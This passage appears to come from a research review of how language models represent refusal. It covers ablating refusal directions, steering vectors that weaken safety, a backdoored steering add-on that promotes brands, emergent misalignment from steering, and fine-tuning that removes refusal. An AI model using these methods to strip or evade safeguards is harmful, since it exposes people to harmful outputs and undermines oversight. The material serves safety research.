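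Several features can carry a behaviour without any of them being a backup for the others. Suppose the activation for a harmful request is (2, 2, 1), and a toy model refuses whenever the first two numbers add up to more than 3. Setting either number to zero then ends the refusal. If the model instead refuses whenever either number exceeds 1, it still refuses after one of them is set to zero. But an attacker could end the refusal by ablating a single direction midway between the first two axes, about (0.71, 0.71, 0), which sets both numbers to zero.

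Three numbers can therefore differ: how many directions are enough to disable refusal, how many carry information about it, and how many could each sustain it alone. Redundancy depends on the third, which is also the hardest to measure.

### Concept cones

Arditi and colleagues computed the original refusal direction as a difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used an optimiser to search for directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged. The directions they found stopped refusals about as well as the difference in means and did less damage. The fall in TruthfulQA scores that Arditi and colleagues had noticed shrank by 40% on average, so part of that fall came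 from estimating the direction as a difference in means.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions. They took N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N and considered every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

These mixtures form a cone, which covers a quarter of a plane with two basis directions and an eighth of three-dimensional space with three. The definition excludes negative values of λ because they would push against refusal. The cone is a concept cone for refusal if every direction in it meets the two requirements.

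All the models tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. Each cone was judged by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. Cones with more dimensions performed worse because more of the sampled directions had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

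A cone does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. The toy model with the sum rule has a two-dimensional cone, even though its rule depends on a single quantity, the total. Adding either of the first two axes, or any positive mixture of them, raises the total, and ablating any of these directions brings it down to 2 or less. If the toy model added up N equal numbers instead of two, deleting one would remove only 1/N of the total, so directions at the edge of a large cone would be weak. Directions at the edge of large cones are also weak in the real models.

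### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

To test for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues needed to know whether removing one direction disturbs another. If r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r alone:

r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x − (x·v)(r·v) = r·x

But this holds only at the point of the ablation. Suppose a later layer adds half of the first number to the second, so that (2, 2, 1) becomes (2, 3, 1). If we delete the first number before that layer, the second stays at 2 instead of rising to 3, so removing one axis reduces the value on a perpendicular axis by a third.

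Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, ablated each direction in turn, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

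They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Searching with this requirement, they still found several directions that affected refusal, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. Ablating the first alone ended refusal for roughly a third of harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction ablated reduced refusal further, and four were needed to outperform the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

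Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. The cumulative gain is good evidence that the directions carry different parts of the signal, but weak evidence that each could sustain refusal alone. If each could, removing one should change very little, yet removing one ended many refusals. The search was also biased towards similar directions. Its example answers came from models that the researchers had altered with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that using the same examples for every direction may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

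### Eleven kinds of refusal

Those directions all came from requests that are unsafe to answer. Models also decline when a request is missing information, needs an ability they lack, or assumes they have a body or a personal life. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including these and refusals of hate speech, help with crime, professional advice and, mistakenly, harmless prompts.

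The paper describes cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical for Gemma 2 9B, but only 18 of the 55 pairs of directions fell in that range, while 26 were more similar and 11 were less similar. Similarity was highest between the directions for hate speech and help with crime, at 0.92, and lowest between those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals, at −0.06. Directions from safety and content-policy refusals formed one cluster, and those from refusals due to missing abilities or missing information formed another.

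Directions with a similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, but they still have a lot in common, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because 10 of the 11 calculations subtracted an average over the same pool of harmless prompts.

Joad and colleagues then steered three models with each direction. At high strength, nearly all the directions made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not. The researchers describe this as a single control knob. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since models that refuse everything are hard to tell apart. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 38–40% of harmless prompts with the directions for missing abilities or information and 56–82% with the others. The direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on Qwen 7B, which refused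 50% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the harmless ones. The researchers had balanced the test set so that both figures would start at 50%.

The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral or legal objections. To check that topic alone did not explain this, the researchers rewrote safety prompts as requests for something the model cannot do, keeping the subject the same. A direction built from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect.

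Ablation produced larger differences between categories than steering did. Ablating one direction derived from safety prompts cut Gemma's refusals to 15% or less in every safety and content-policy category. In the four other categories, Joad and colleagues reported remaining refusal of roughly 30–50% across the three models, although the individual figures range from 11% to 49%. They chose the test prompts based on Gemma's refusals, so the figures for the other two models do not show how much ablation changed refusal.

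### Why directions can steer alike and ablate differently

Many directions can induce refusal even when few can remove it. Suppose the decision to refuse depends on the component along one direction u. If another direction d has cosine similarity c to u, steering with a·d raises the component along u by a·c. When c is 0.5, steering with d takes twice the strength that steering with u would, but it can produce the same effect.

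Ablation has no strength to turn up. If the activation is m·u, its component along d is mc. Ablation subtracts mc·d, which lowers the component along u by mc². What remains is

m − mc² = m(1 − c²).

With c = 0.5, three quarters of the signal survives. Even with c = 0.9, about a fifth does.

Joad and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In Gemma, all 11 directions could make the model refuse, but ablating any one of them stopped at most 14% of refusals on prompts pooled from all the categories. Ablating a direction built from better-chosen prompts stopped 81%. The calculation assumes a single u and ignores everything else in the activation, so it shows that one mechanism could explain these results, but not that there is only one.

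### Shared features and dormant features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine what the directions have in common. At each of three layers of Gemma, they ranked the 16,384 SAE features for each kind of refusal by how much more often the features were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. Any two categories shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 features. Steering with the average of just ten top features raised both refusal and over-refusal, much as the original directions had.

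They describe this as a shared core with a tail of specialised features. Some specialised features, for example, were active on requests to write harassment, and others on requests to transcribe audio. A language model wrote the feature labels, and it sometimes labelled the same shared feature as being about harm in one dataset and about missing abilities in another, so the labels are less reliable than the overlap in features between datasets.

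Shared features explain why one intervention can affect many kinds of refusal, but not whether any feature can take over when others are removed. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for a small set of SAE features whose removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer. They succeeded on 70% of the prompts with Llama and 33% with Gemma, using 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features produced no harmful answers from Llama and five from Gemma.

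Many of these critical features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which they mattered. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature would be expected to have no effect. They infer that the inactive features become active once the others are removed and sustain the refusal. Recordings from Llama support this, since 74% of its inactive features became active after that removal.

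Some details count against this apparent redundancy. In Llama, about 97% of the newly active features switched on at the marker that opens every text. Llama computes each activation from the current and earlier tokens only, so at that marker it has no information about the request. A feature that switches on there is responding to the intervention, not to harmful content. It may still push later tokens towards refusal. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features to high values in Gemma, the model output "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question." But a backup that cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones is crude. Ahmad and colleagues' doubts about self-repair also apply here, because removing one signal can also remove whatever was suppressing another.

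The dormant features would offer little protection against directional ablation in any case. Prakash and colleagues chose candidate features that point in roughly the same direction as the refusal vector, so ablating that direction weakens all of them together, as ablating the midway direction did in the toy model. Their evidence also depends on which SAEs they used. They note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

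### Recognising harm and declining to help

Another argument against a single direction is that refusing takes two steps, detecting that a request is harmful and then declining it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens that follow. The two directions had separable effects, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place.

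Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, saw a similar split in several small models under an attack that acts on the start of the answer. The models complied with requests even though their activations still clearly marked those requests as harmful. This is partly inevitable, because the attack acts after the model has processed the request. In the Qwen models, the whole activation predicted refusal better than any single direction obtained by contrasting prompts, but one model from another family was an exception.

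The separation means that at least two directions carry information relevant to refusal, but one may not be able to replace the other. If the refusal step depends on the harm signal, disrupting either one is enough to prevent refusal.

How much of a model's knowledge about right and wrong feeds into refusal? Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3 7B with 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. The experiment swapped part of the activations between the two requests in a pair, restricted to a set of directions that carry moral content, and measured how far this shifted the model along its refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgement. The results are shares of the shift that an unrestricted swap produces:

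| Number of moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The effect on refusal levelled off after three moral directions, at about the level a single harm direction produced. This would explain why an edit can remove refusal without damaging moral judgement in OLMo-3. But the sample is small, and the uncertainty interval for the gap between the two effects includes zero. Llama 3.1 8B did not show the same pattern. At a comparable depth, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on judgement.

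### One dimension for safety, more for refusal in general

The best evidence that one direction is enough to control refusal comes from an experiment that tested several and found no benefit from using more than one. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions needed to both induce and suppress it reliably. Control should improve with each added dimension up to that number, but not beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. To suppress refusal, they removed the components along all the directions in a set at once. They counted an intervention as successful only if the answer was also coherent.

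For refusals of harmful requests, the steering dimensionality was one, meaning that a single direction was enough to cause or prevent refusal and further directions added little. This was still true when the prompt told the model to decline harmful requests. The Llama-2 models of the previous section, by contrast, could refuse without the direction when their system prompt contained safety guidelines. Three ways of extracting the direction worked in Qwen, and two of them worked in Llama, so there may be several directions that are each enough on their own.

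Wang and colleagues then studied refusal in general. They had a model answer harmless questions both helpfully and with a refusal, and extracted directions from the difference between the two. Even five dimensions did not give reliable control over refusal. In Llama, removing them did not suppress refusal in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, removing them changed some refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The safety directions also had little effect on these refusals.

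Part of this contrast comes from the task. To test general refusal, the researchers instructed the models to refuse every request, so a model could stop refusing only by also disobeying an instruction. They also recorded the activations at the end of a finished answer, after the decision to refuse, so those directions may reflect how a refusal reads more than what causes it. Still, the result shows that a direction for safety refusals does not control refusal in general, which agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that refusals remained outside the safety categories.

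### Models where one direction is not enough

The reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest exception to the single-direction account. Reblitz-Richardson ablated three candidate directions and tested the model on new harmful requests from many categories. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals, and the one from the last token of the model's reasoning reversed none. The third, averaged over the whole reasoning, ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, so none of these counted as successes.

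Marbut and colleagues, by contrast, obtained high success rates on three mixture-of-experts models, including this one, by subtracting a difference-in-means vector. Both results can be right, because subtraction can push the activations well past zero, while ablation removes only the existing component. The calculation above shows how much difference this can make when the direction is only partly aligned with the one that matters.

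Whether the model refuses may also change during its reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments against complying into the reasoning, the model refused all seven harmless requests tested. Inserting arguments for complying turned six of ten refusals into answers. If the outcome can still change during reasoning, a direction measured at the end of the prompt cannot determine it.

Llama 3.1 8B was a partial exception. In the same study, an edit based on one direction reduced refusals from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random edits of the same size hardly changed it. Other layers in Llama may have restored some of the signal, because this edit altered the matrices of only one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues altered every matrix that writes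 to the residual stream.

GPT-OSS-20B came out in 2025, and newer models may be harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and concluded that resistance to refusal removal depended on the pair, the method and the search budget, not on generation alone.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the tests?

The choice of judge explains a little of this difference. On answers to XSTest prompts, Joad and colleagues found that the WildGuard classifier agreed with the human consensus 96.3% of the time, and matching stock phrases agreed 90.0% of the time. These figures exclude the 11% of answers on which the human annotators disagreed, many of which mixed a disclaimer with some help. Young cites a less favourable comparison, in which agreement beyond chance was 0.61 for WildGuard and 0.37 for keyword matching, where 1 would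 be perfect. In Young's own tests on edited models, the two judges differed by an average of seven percentage points per model. Errors of that size could change the ranking of two similar methods, but they cannot account for the difference between 4% and 90%.

Coherence filters can change whether one direction appears to be enough. Without a filter, Reblitz-Richardson's averaged direction would have ended 88% of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, which would have looked like further support for the single-direction account. Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen with three or five dimensions would also have looked better. Excluding incoherent answers is reasonable, but it means that "one direction is not enough" can describe either a direction that has no effect on refusal or one that the model also needs to answer coherently.

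The prompts used to build a direction matter even more. Joad and colleagues built two directions for Gemma from the same dataset, each using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, but selected the prompts differently. Ablating one direction ended 1.8% of refusals, and ablating the other ended 75.8%. In Qwen 7B, five random draws from a mixture of all the categories gave directions whose ablation ended between 17% and 64% of refusals. A failed ablation may therefore be due more to the choice of prompts than to the model, and a study that tests only one direction cannot distinguish these explanations.

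The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. Young found that the newer of two Gemma models kept more refusals than the older one after refusal directions were removed, but the difference came from a collection of requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, the older model kept more refusals.

The details of the intervention can matter as much as the direction. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal by editing the weights. Projecting the refusal direction out of the activations at a single layer, without changing the weights, turned 17 refusals into answers but 33 answers into refusals on 100 harmful requests. Five random directions changed none of the decisions, so the refusal direction mattered in both cases.

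## Can steering a model for another purpose weaken its safety behaviour?

Developers steer models for many purposes unrelated to refusal, such as making answers less flattering or keeping them in a fixed format. But all features share the same residual stream, so a vector added for one of these purposes can also change the activations' component along the refusal direction.

### How an unrelated vector changes refusal

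Suppose a developer adds m·v to an activation x, where v is the steering vector and m sets its strength. The component along the refusal direction r becomes

(x + m·v)·r = x·r + m·(v·r)

Since r has length 1, v·r equals |v| cos(v, r), where |v| is the length of v and cos(v, r) is the cosine similarity between v and r. Steering therefore changes the refusal component by m·|v|·cos(v, r).

If |v| = 10, the cosine is −0.3 and m = 1.5, the component along r falls by 4.5. In the three-number example from the first section, harmful requests averaged 6.4 along r and harmless ones 1.4. Steering would lower the harmful average to 1.9, close to the harmless one. Here v is only about 17 degrees from being perpendicular to r, so a long vector can greatly reduce the component along r even when the two directions overlap little. With a positive cosine, the same steering would make the model refuse more.

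### Does the overlap predict the damage?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in real models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Four were Qwen2.5 models, and the others were Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. The vectors stood for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Each was a difference in means between multiple-choice answers that showed the trait and answers that showed its opposite. The researchers gave the steered models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

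Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The changes were usually below 15 points on plain requests and much larger with the templates. For example, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests before steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when the researchers also used a simple attack.

A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. Sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but so did self-awareness, while a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. Under one of the templates, it explained 85–91% of the variance in how quickly attack success rose or fell with m in the five larger models. It explained only 2% in Qwen2.5-3B, where there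 was little variation to explain because steering changed the attack success rate by an average of just 1.4 points under this template.

The relationship was also steeper in larger models. Lowering the cosine by 0.1 was associated with an extra 19 points of attack success per unit of m in Qwen2.5-32B, but less than 4 in Llama-2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But the change in the refusal component also depends on |v|, which the cosine doesn't measure. If larger models have longer steering vectors, the same pattern would appear without any difference in sensitivity.

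The overlap also affected harmless requests. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which pointed partly along the refusal direction, sharply increased over-refusal in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector pointed the other way and reduced over-refusal.

### Removing the overlap

To test whether the overlap causes the damage or only correlates with it, Li and colleagues removed the overlap from each steering vector by directional ablation. Adding the resulting vector, v′, leaves the refusal component unchanged at that point in the network. If changing this component were the only cause of the damage, steering with v′ would not affect safety. But the average change in attack success shrank by only 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. In Qwen2.5-14B under one template, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

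The overlap predicts the damage well but accounts for little of it, possibly because steering vectors that oppose one feature behind refusal also tend to oppose others. Suppose refusal depends equally on five features, and any steering vector that opposes one of them opposes the other four by the same amount. The cosine with the first feature would then predict the total damage perfectly, but removing that overlap would prevent only a fifth of it. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may turn what remains of the vector into a new change along r.

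A follow-up supports the idea that the standard refusal direction is only part of the cause. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used an optimiser to search for a better direction to remove from the steering vector. They asked it to restore refusal of harmful requests while preserving the intended effect of steering and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, across three steered traits and seven attack scenarios:

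| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction brought all three models close to or below their original rates, and between 88% and 113% of the intended change in behaviour remained on average. Much of the safety loss can therefore be removed while keeping most of the vectors' intended effect. However, this doesn't show that the learned direction originally caused the loss. The optimisation objective rewarded making the model refuse more than it did before steering, and the two Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. The rest of their vectors must have strengthened refusal, which could have offset damage from other sources.

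### Random vectors and harmless features

Overlap is harder to use as an explanation when the steering vectors are random. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from several families with random vectors. Without steering, the models complied with none of the harmful test requests. In the paper's revised version, random steering raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. In a test of 1,000 random vectors on all 100 JailbreakBench requests, average compliance was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

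General damage to the models does not explain these figures. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, and at the steering strength they used, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%. They also checked 100 answers that their automated judge had labelled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels.

A random vector has almost no overlap with the refusal direction. If v is a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of its d components add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/d. We can choose the axes so that r is one of them, which makes the typical size of cos(v, r) equal to

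√(1/d)

With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. In the earlier example, a steering vector of length 15 lowered the refusal component by 4.5. A random vector with the typical cosine would need a length of 288 to lower it that much, and half of all random vectors would raise it instead.

The overlap stays small even if refusal involves several directions. In d dimensions, the typical overlap between a random vector and an n-dimensional subspace is √(n/d). For the largest refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, which had five dimensions, the overlap would be about 0.035. An overlap of 0.3 would require a refusal space of nearly 370 dimensions.

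The low starting rate partly explains why random steering raises compliance on average. A random vector that strengthens refusal cannot push compliance below 0%, so average compliance will be above zero even if random vectors weaken and strengthen refusal equally often. Some refusals may also be close to the point where the model would comply, so a small push is enough. This would fit the large differences between types of request. Random steering of Llama succeeded on 13% of attempts in the fraud and deception category, but on only 0.1% in the sexual content category.

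Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had published for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the full set of harmful requests, steering with these features raised compliance about as much as steering with random vectors, though on a single test request the features raised it by 1–4 points more. The most effective features had harmless labels such as "brand identity" and "modal verbs". One of them also made the model comply with harmful requests through Goodfire's public steering interface, which requires no access to the weights.

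Of the 1,000 features, 817 worked on at least one request. That is less alarming than it sounds, because if each attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, 99% of features would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The uneven spread of successes is more revealing. One feature worked on 35 requests, far more than chance would explain, so some features are much more dangerous than others. But success in one category of harm poorly predicted success in another, so a provider cannot identify the dangerous features with a few test prompts.

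Korznikov and colleagues also compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. Among the seven most effective features, four had small positive values and three had small negative ones. The most effective had a cosine similarity of only 0.005. Direct overlap with the refusal direction therefore cannot explain why these features worked.

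### What else could weaken refusal?

Two vectors that point in different directions may still act on the same parts of the network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors for two small models in three ways, one by taking a difference in means and two by training. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect of the difference-in-means vector. The connections that mattered for one vector also worked for the others, even though the cosine similarities between vectors were only 0.10–0.42. A random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

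A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two vectors work in different ways. However, all three methods were designed to control refusal, and even a cosine of 0.10 is about five times the typical cosine between random vectors in models of this size. The experiment does not show whether a random vector, or a feature for brand identity, would affect refusal through the same connections.

Another explanation concerns the first few words of the answer. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a developer steers a model for ordinary users and an attacker can only send prompts. They steered Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B either to refuse fewer harmless requests or to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

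Both kinds of steering worked as intended. Compliance steering reduced Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers in Llama-2 from 61% to 74%. But both also made the models less safe on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. Compliance steering raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%.

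The JSON result is more informative than the compliance result because the JSON vector came from a task unrelated to safety, contrasting prompts with and without a formatting instruction. The compliance vector came from contrasting refusing and complying with harmless requests, so we should expect it to oppose refusal.

Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that rewrites harmful requests succeeded on 77% of them against unsteered Llama-2, on 95% with compliance steering, and on about 89% with JSON steering. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but the researchers tested these on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, represents two more successes.

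Xiong and colleagues explain these results by the fact that each token of an answer depends on the ones before it. If y is the answer to a request x, then

P(y | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)

where P stands for probability. A model that opens with an apology will probably go on to refuse. A model that opens with "Sure", or with the bracket that starts a JSON answer, has already moved away from its usual form of refusal and tends to continue in the same way. Steering would then have to change only the opening to make a harmful answer much more likely.

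To test this, the researchers measured how much steering changed the model's probabilities for each token of an existing answer. The change was largest in the first few tokens and then levelled off. This is what the explanation predicts, but it doesn't show that the opening causes the rest of the answer to be less safe. A stronger test would be to start steering only after the model has written its opening and see whether it still becomes less safe.

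They also found that steering changed how the models represent requests. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups in the activations, and steering moved many harmful prompts towards the harmless group. In one late layer, 61% of harmful prompts crossed the boundary with compliance steering and 58% with JSON steering. These percentages are rough because the researchers drew the boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances.

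The overlap calculation also applies to this second finding, but with a different direction. If the model judges harm by the component along some direction w, steering changes that judgement by m·|v|·cos(v, w). Models can represent harm and refusal separately, as described in the previous section, so a vector could be perpendicular to the refusal direction r and still prevent refusal by making a request look harmless. This could explain why removing the overlap with r helped so little in Li and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't explain the results for random vectors, which overlap as little with w as with r.

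More than one of these explanations can be true. For trait vectors, overlap with the refusal direction is clearly part of the cause, and overlap with other directions that refusal relies on probably adds to it. For random vectors, the best guess is that large disturbances change many later computations a little, which is enough to make the model comply when it was already close to complying.

### Steering that causes broad misalignment

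Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could cause this effect in a model without the harmful training. They fine-tuned a copy of each of six models on insecure code, averaged the difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same prompts, and steered the original with the result.

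The share of harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer rose in every model. In Qwen3.5-27B it rose from 0% to 23% on one public test set and from 0% to 35% on another. Qwen2.5-32B had the largest increases, from 2% to 58% and from 4% to 62%. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also had an effect, so the result did not depend on code. Vectors from models trained on secure code caused no comparable increase, which suggests that the harmful content of the training examples mattered.

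Steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned copies that the steering vectors came from. In Qwen3.5-27B, the fine-tuned copy's rates of harmful answers were 20% and 29%. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can pose a greater risk than the fine-tuning itself. However, the comparison depends on the steering strength. As they varied it, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37% and then fell to zero. At the highest strength, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent, so the fall to zero does not mean that the model had become safe.

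"Misalignment" also has a narrow meaning here. Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so the experiment shows that refusal fails across many subjects. Studies of emergent misalignment usually use open-ended questions to test whether a model brings up harmful ideas unprompted. This experiment doesn't test whether the vectors have that effect.

### The cost of strengthening refusal

If steering can weaken refusal by accident, a developer might also try using it to strengthen refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's activations, looked for features that were active while the model refused a single dangerous request, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals when they raised it. They held this feature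 at a high value for every token.

Two strengths of steering produced the following results, in percent. The refusal rates come from one set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of which imitate real jailbreaks:

| Measure | No steering | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
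| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Unlike the over-refusal, the loss of ability was unexpected. Phi-3 Mini never refused a benchmark question, so its scores fell because it gave more wrong answers. With strong steering, its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

A system prompt that told the model to consider safety did far less damage, lowering MMLU accuracy by less than one point, but it raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 69.5%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation had an average success rate of 29% with the prompt, 33% with strong steering, and 56% with neither.

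These drops in performance contrast with the experiments in which researchers removed the refusal direction and ordinary test scores hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with the model's general abilities. The difference could also come from how much each method changes the model's activations. In the three-number example, harmless requests average 1.4 along r, so ablation changes them by 1.4 on average, while raising them to the harmful average of 6.4 would change them by 5. Holding a feature at a high value likewise makes a large change at every token, even where refusal plays no part. If that is the main cause, steering only when a request looks harmful should reduce performance much less.

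### Shared steering vectors

Developers often publish steering vectors for others to download, which creates an opportunity for deliberate misuse. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source libraries that load and apply such vectors, including IBM's activation-steering and the control vectors in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. They found the same three weaknesses in all eight:

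- No library checks a digital signature or a hash, a short code computed from a file that reveals whether anyone has changed it. Users therefore cannot confirm who made a vector or whether it is the original.
- Every library lets an add-on read and change the activations at any layer. Seven of the eight also give it access to the computer's files, and four can run code hidden in a file as soon as the user loads it.
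- None watches for unusual changes to the activations while the model runs.

To show what an attacker could do with this access, Yan and colleagues made an add-on that strengthened refusal, as advertised, but also promoted particular brands. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers to shopping questions that mentioned a certain soft drink rose from 27% to 98%. Refusals of harmful requests also rose, from 84% to 98%, so a user who checked only refusals would have concluded that the add-on worked well.

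Signatures would make it harder to pass off an altered file as the original, but a signed vector can still be unsafe. The developer of the JSON vector in Xiong and colleagues' study had no harmful intent, and signing the vector would not have changed its effect. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model for safety with the vector in place, and repeating the tests whenever the vector or its strength changes. These tests might still miss a hidden function like the brand promotion, because a tester would have to know what to look for.

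Yan and colleagues also propose a defence that suppresses abnormal changes to the activations while the model runs and corrects how the activations develop from layer to layer. It reduced the success of their own attack by 80% in the one configuration they report. They describe the method only briefly, and give no figures for its effect on legitimate steering or its performance against an attacker who knows about it. Legitimate steering also changes the activations artificially, so the defence has to distinguish it from an attack. The experiments with harmless features suggest that this will be difficult, because a vector can weaken refusal without pointing noticeably along the refusal direction.

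## How does fine-tuning act on the same features?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effect on refusal stays in the model, while a steering vector's effect ends when someone removes the vector. Fine-tuning also requires no knowledge of the model's internals, only examples to train on.

### What researchers found in 2023

Soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested what this could do to refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 7B on several datasets and gave both models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning:

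| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

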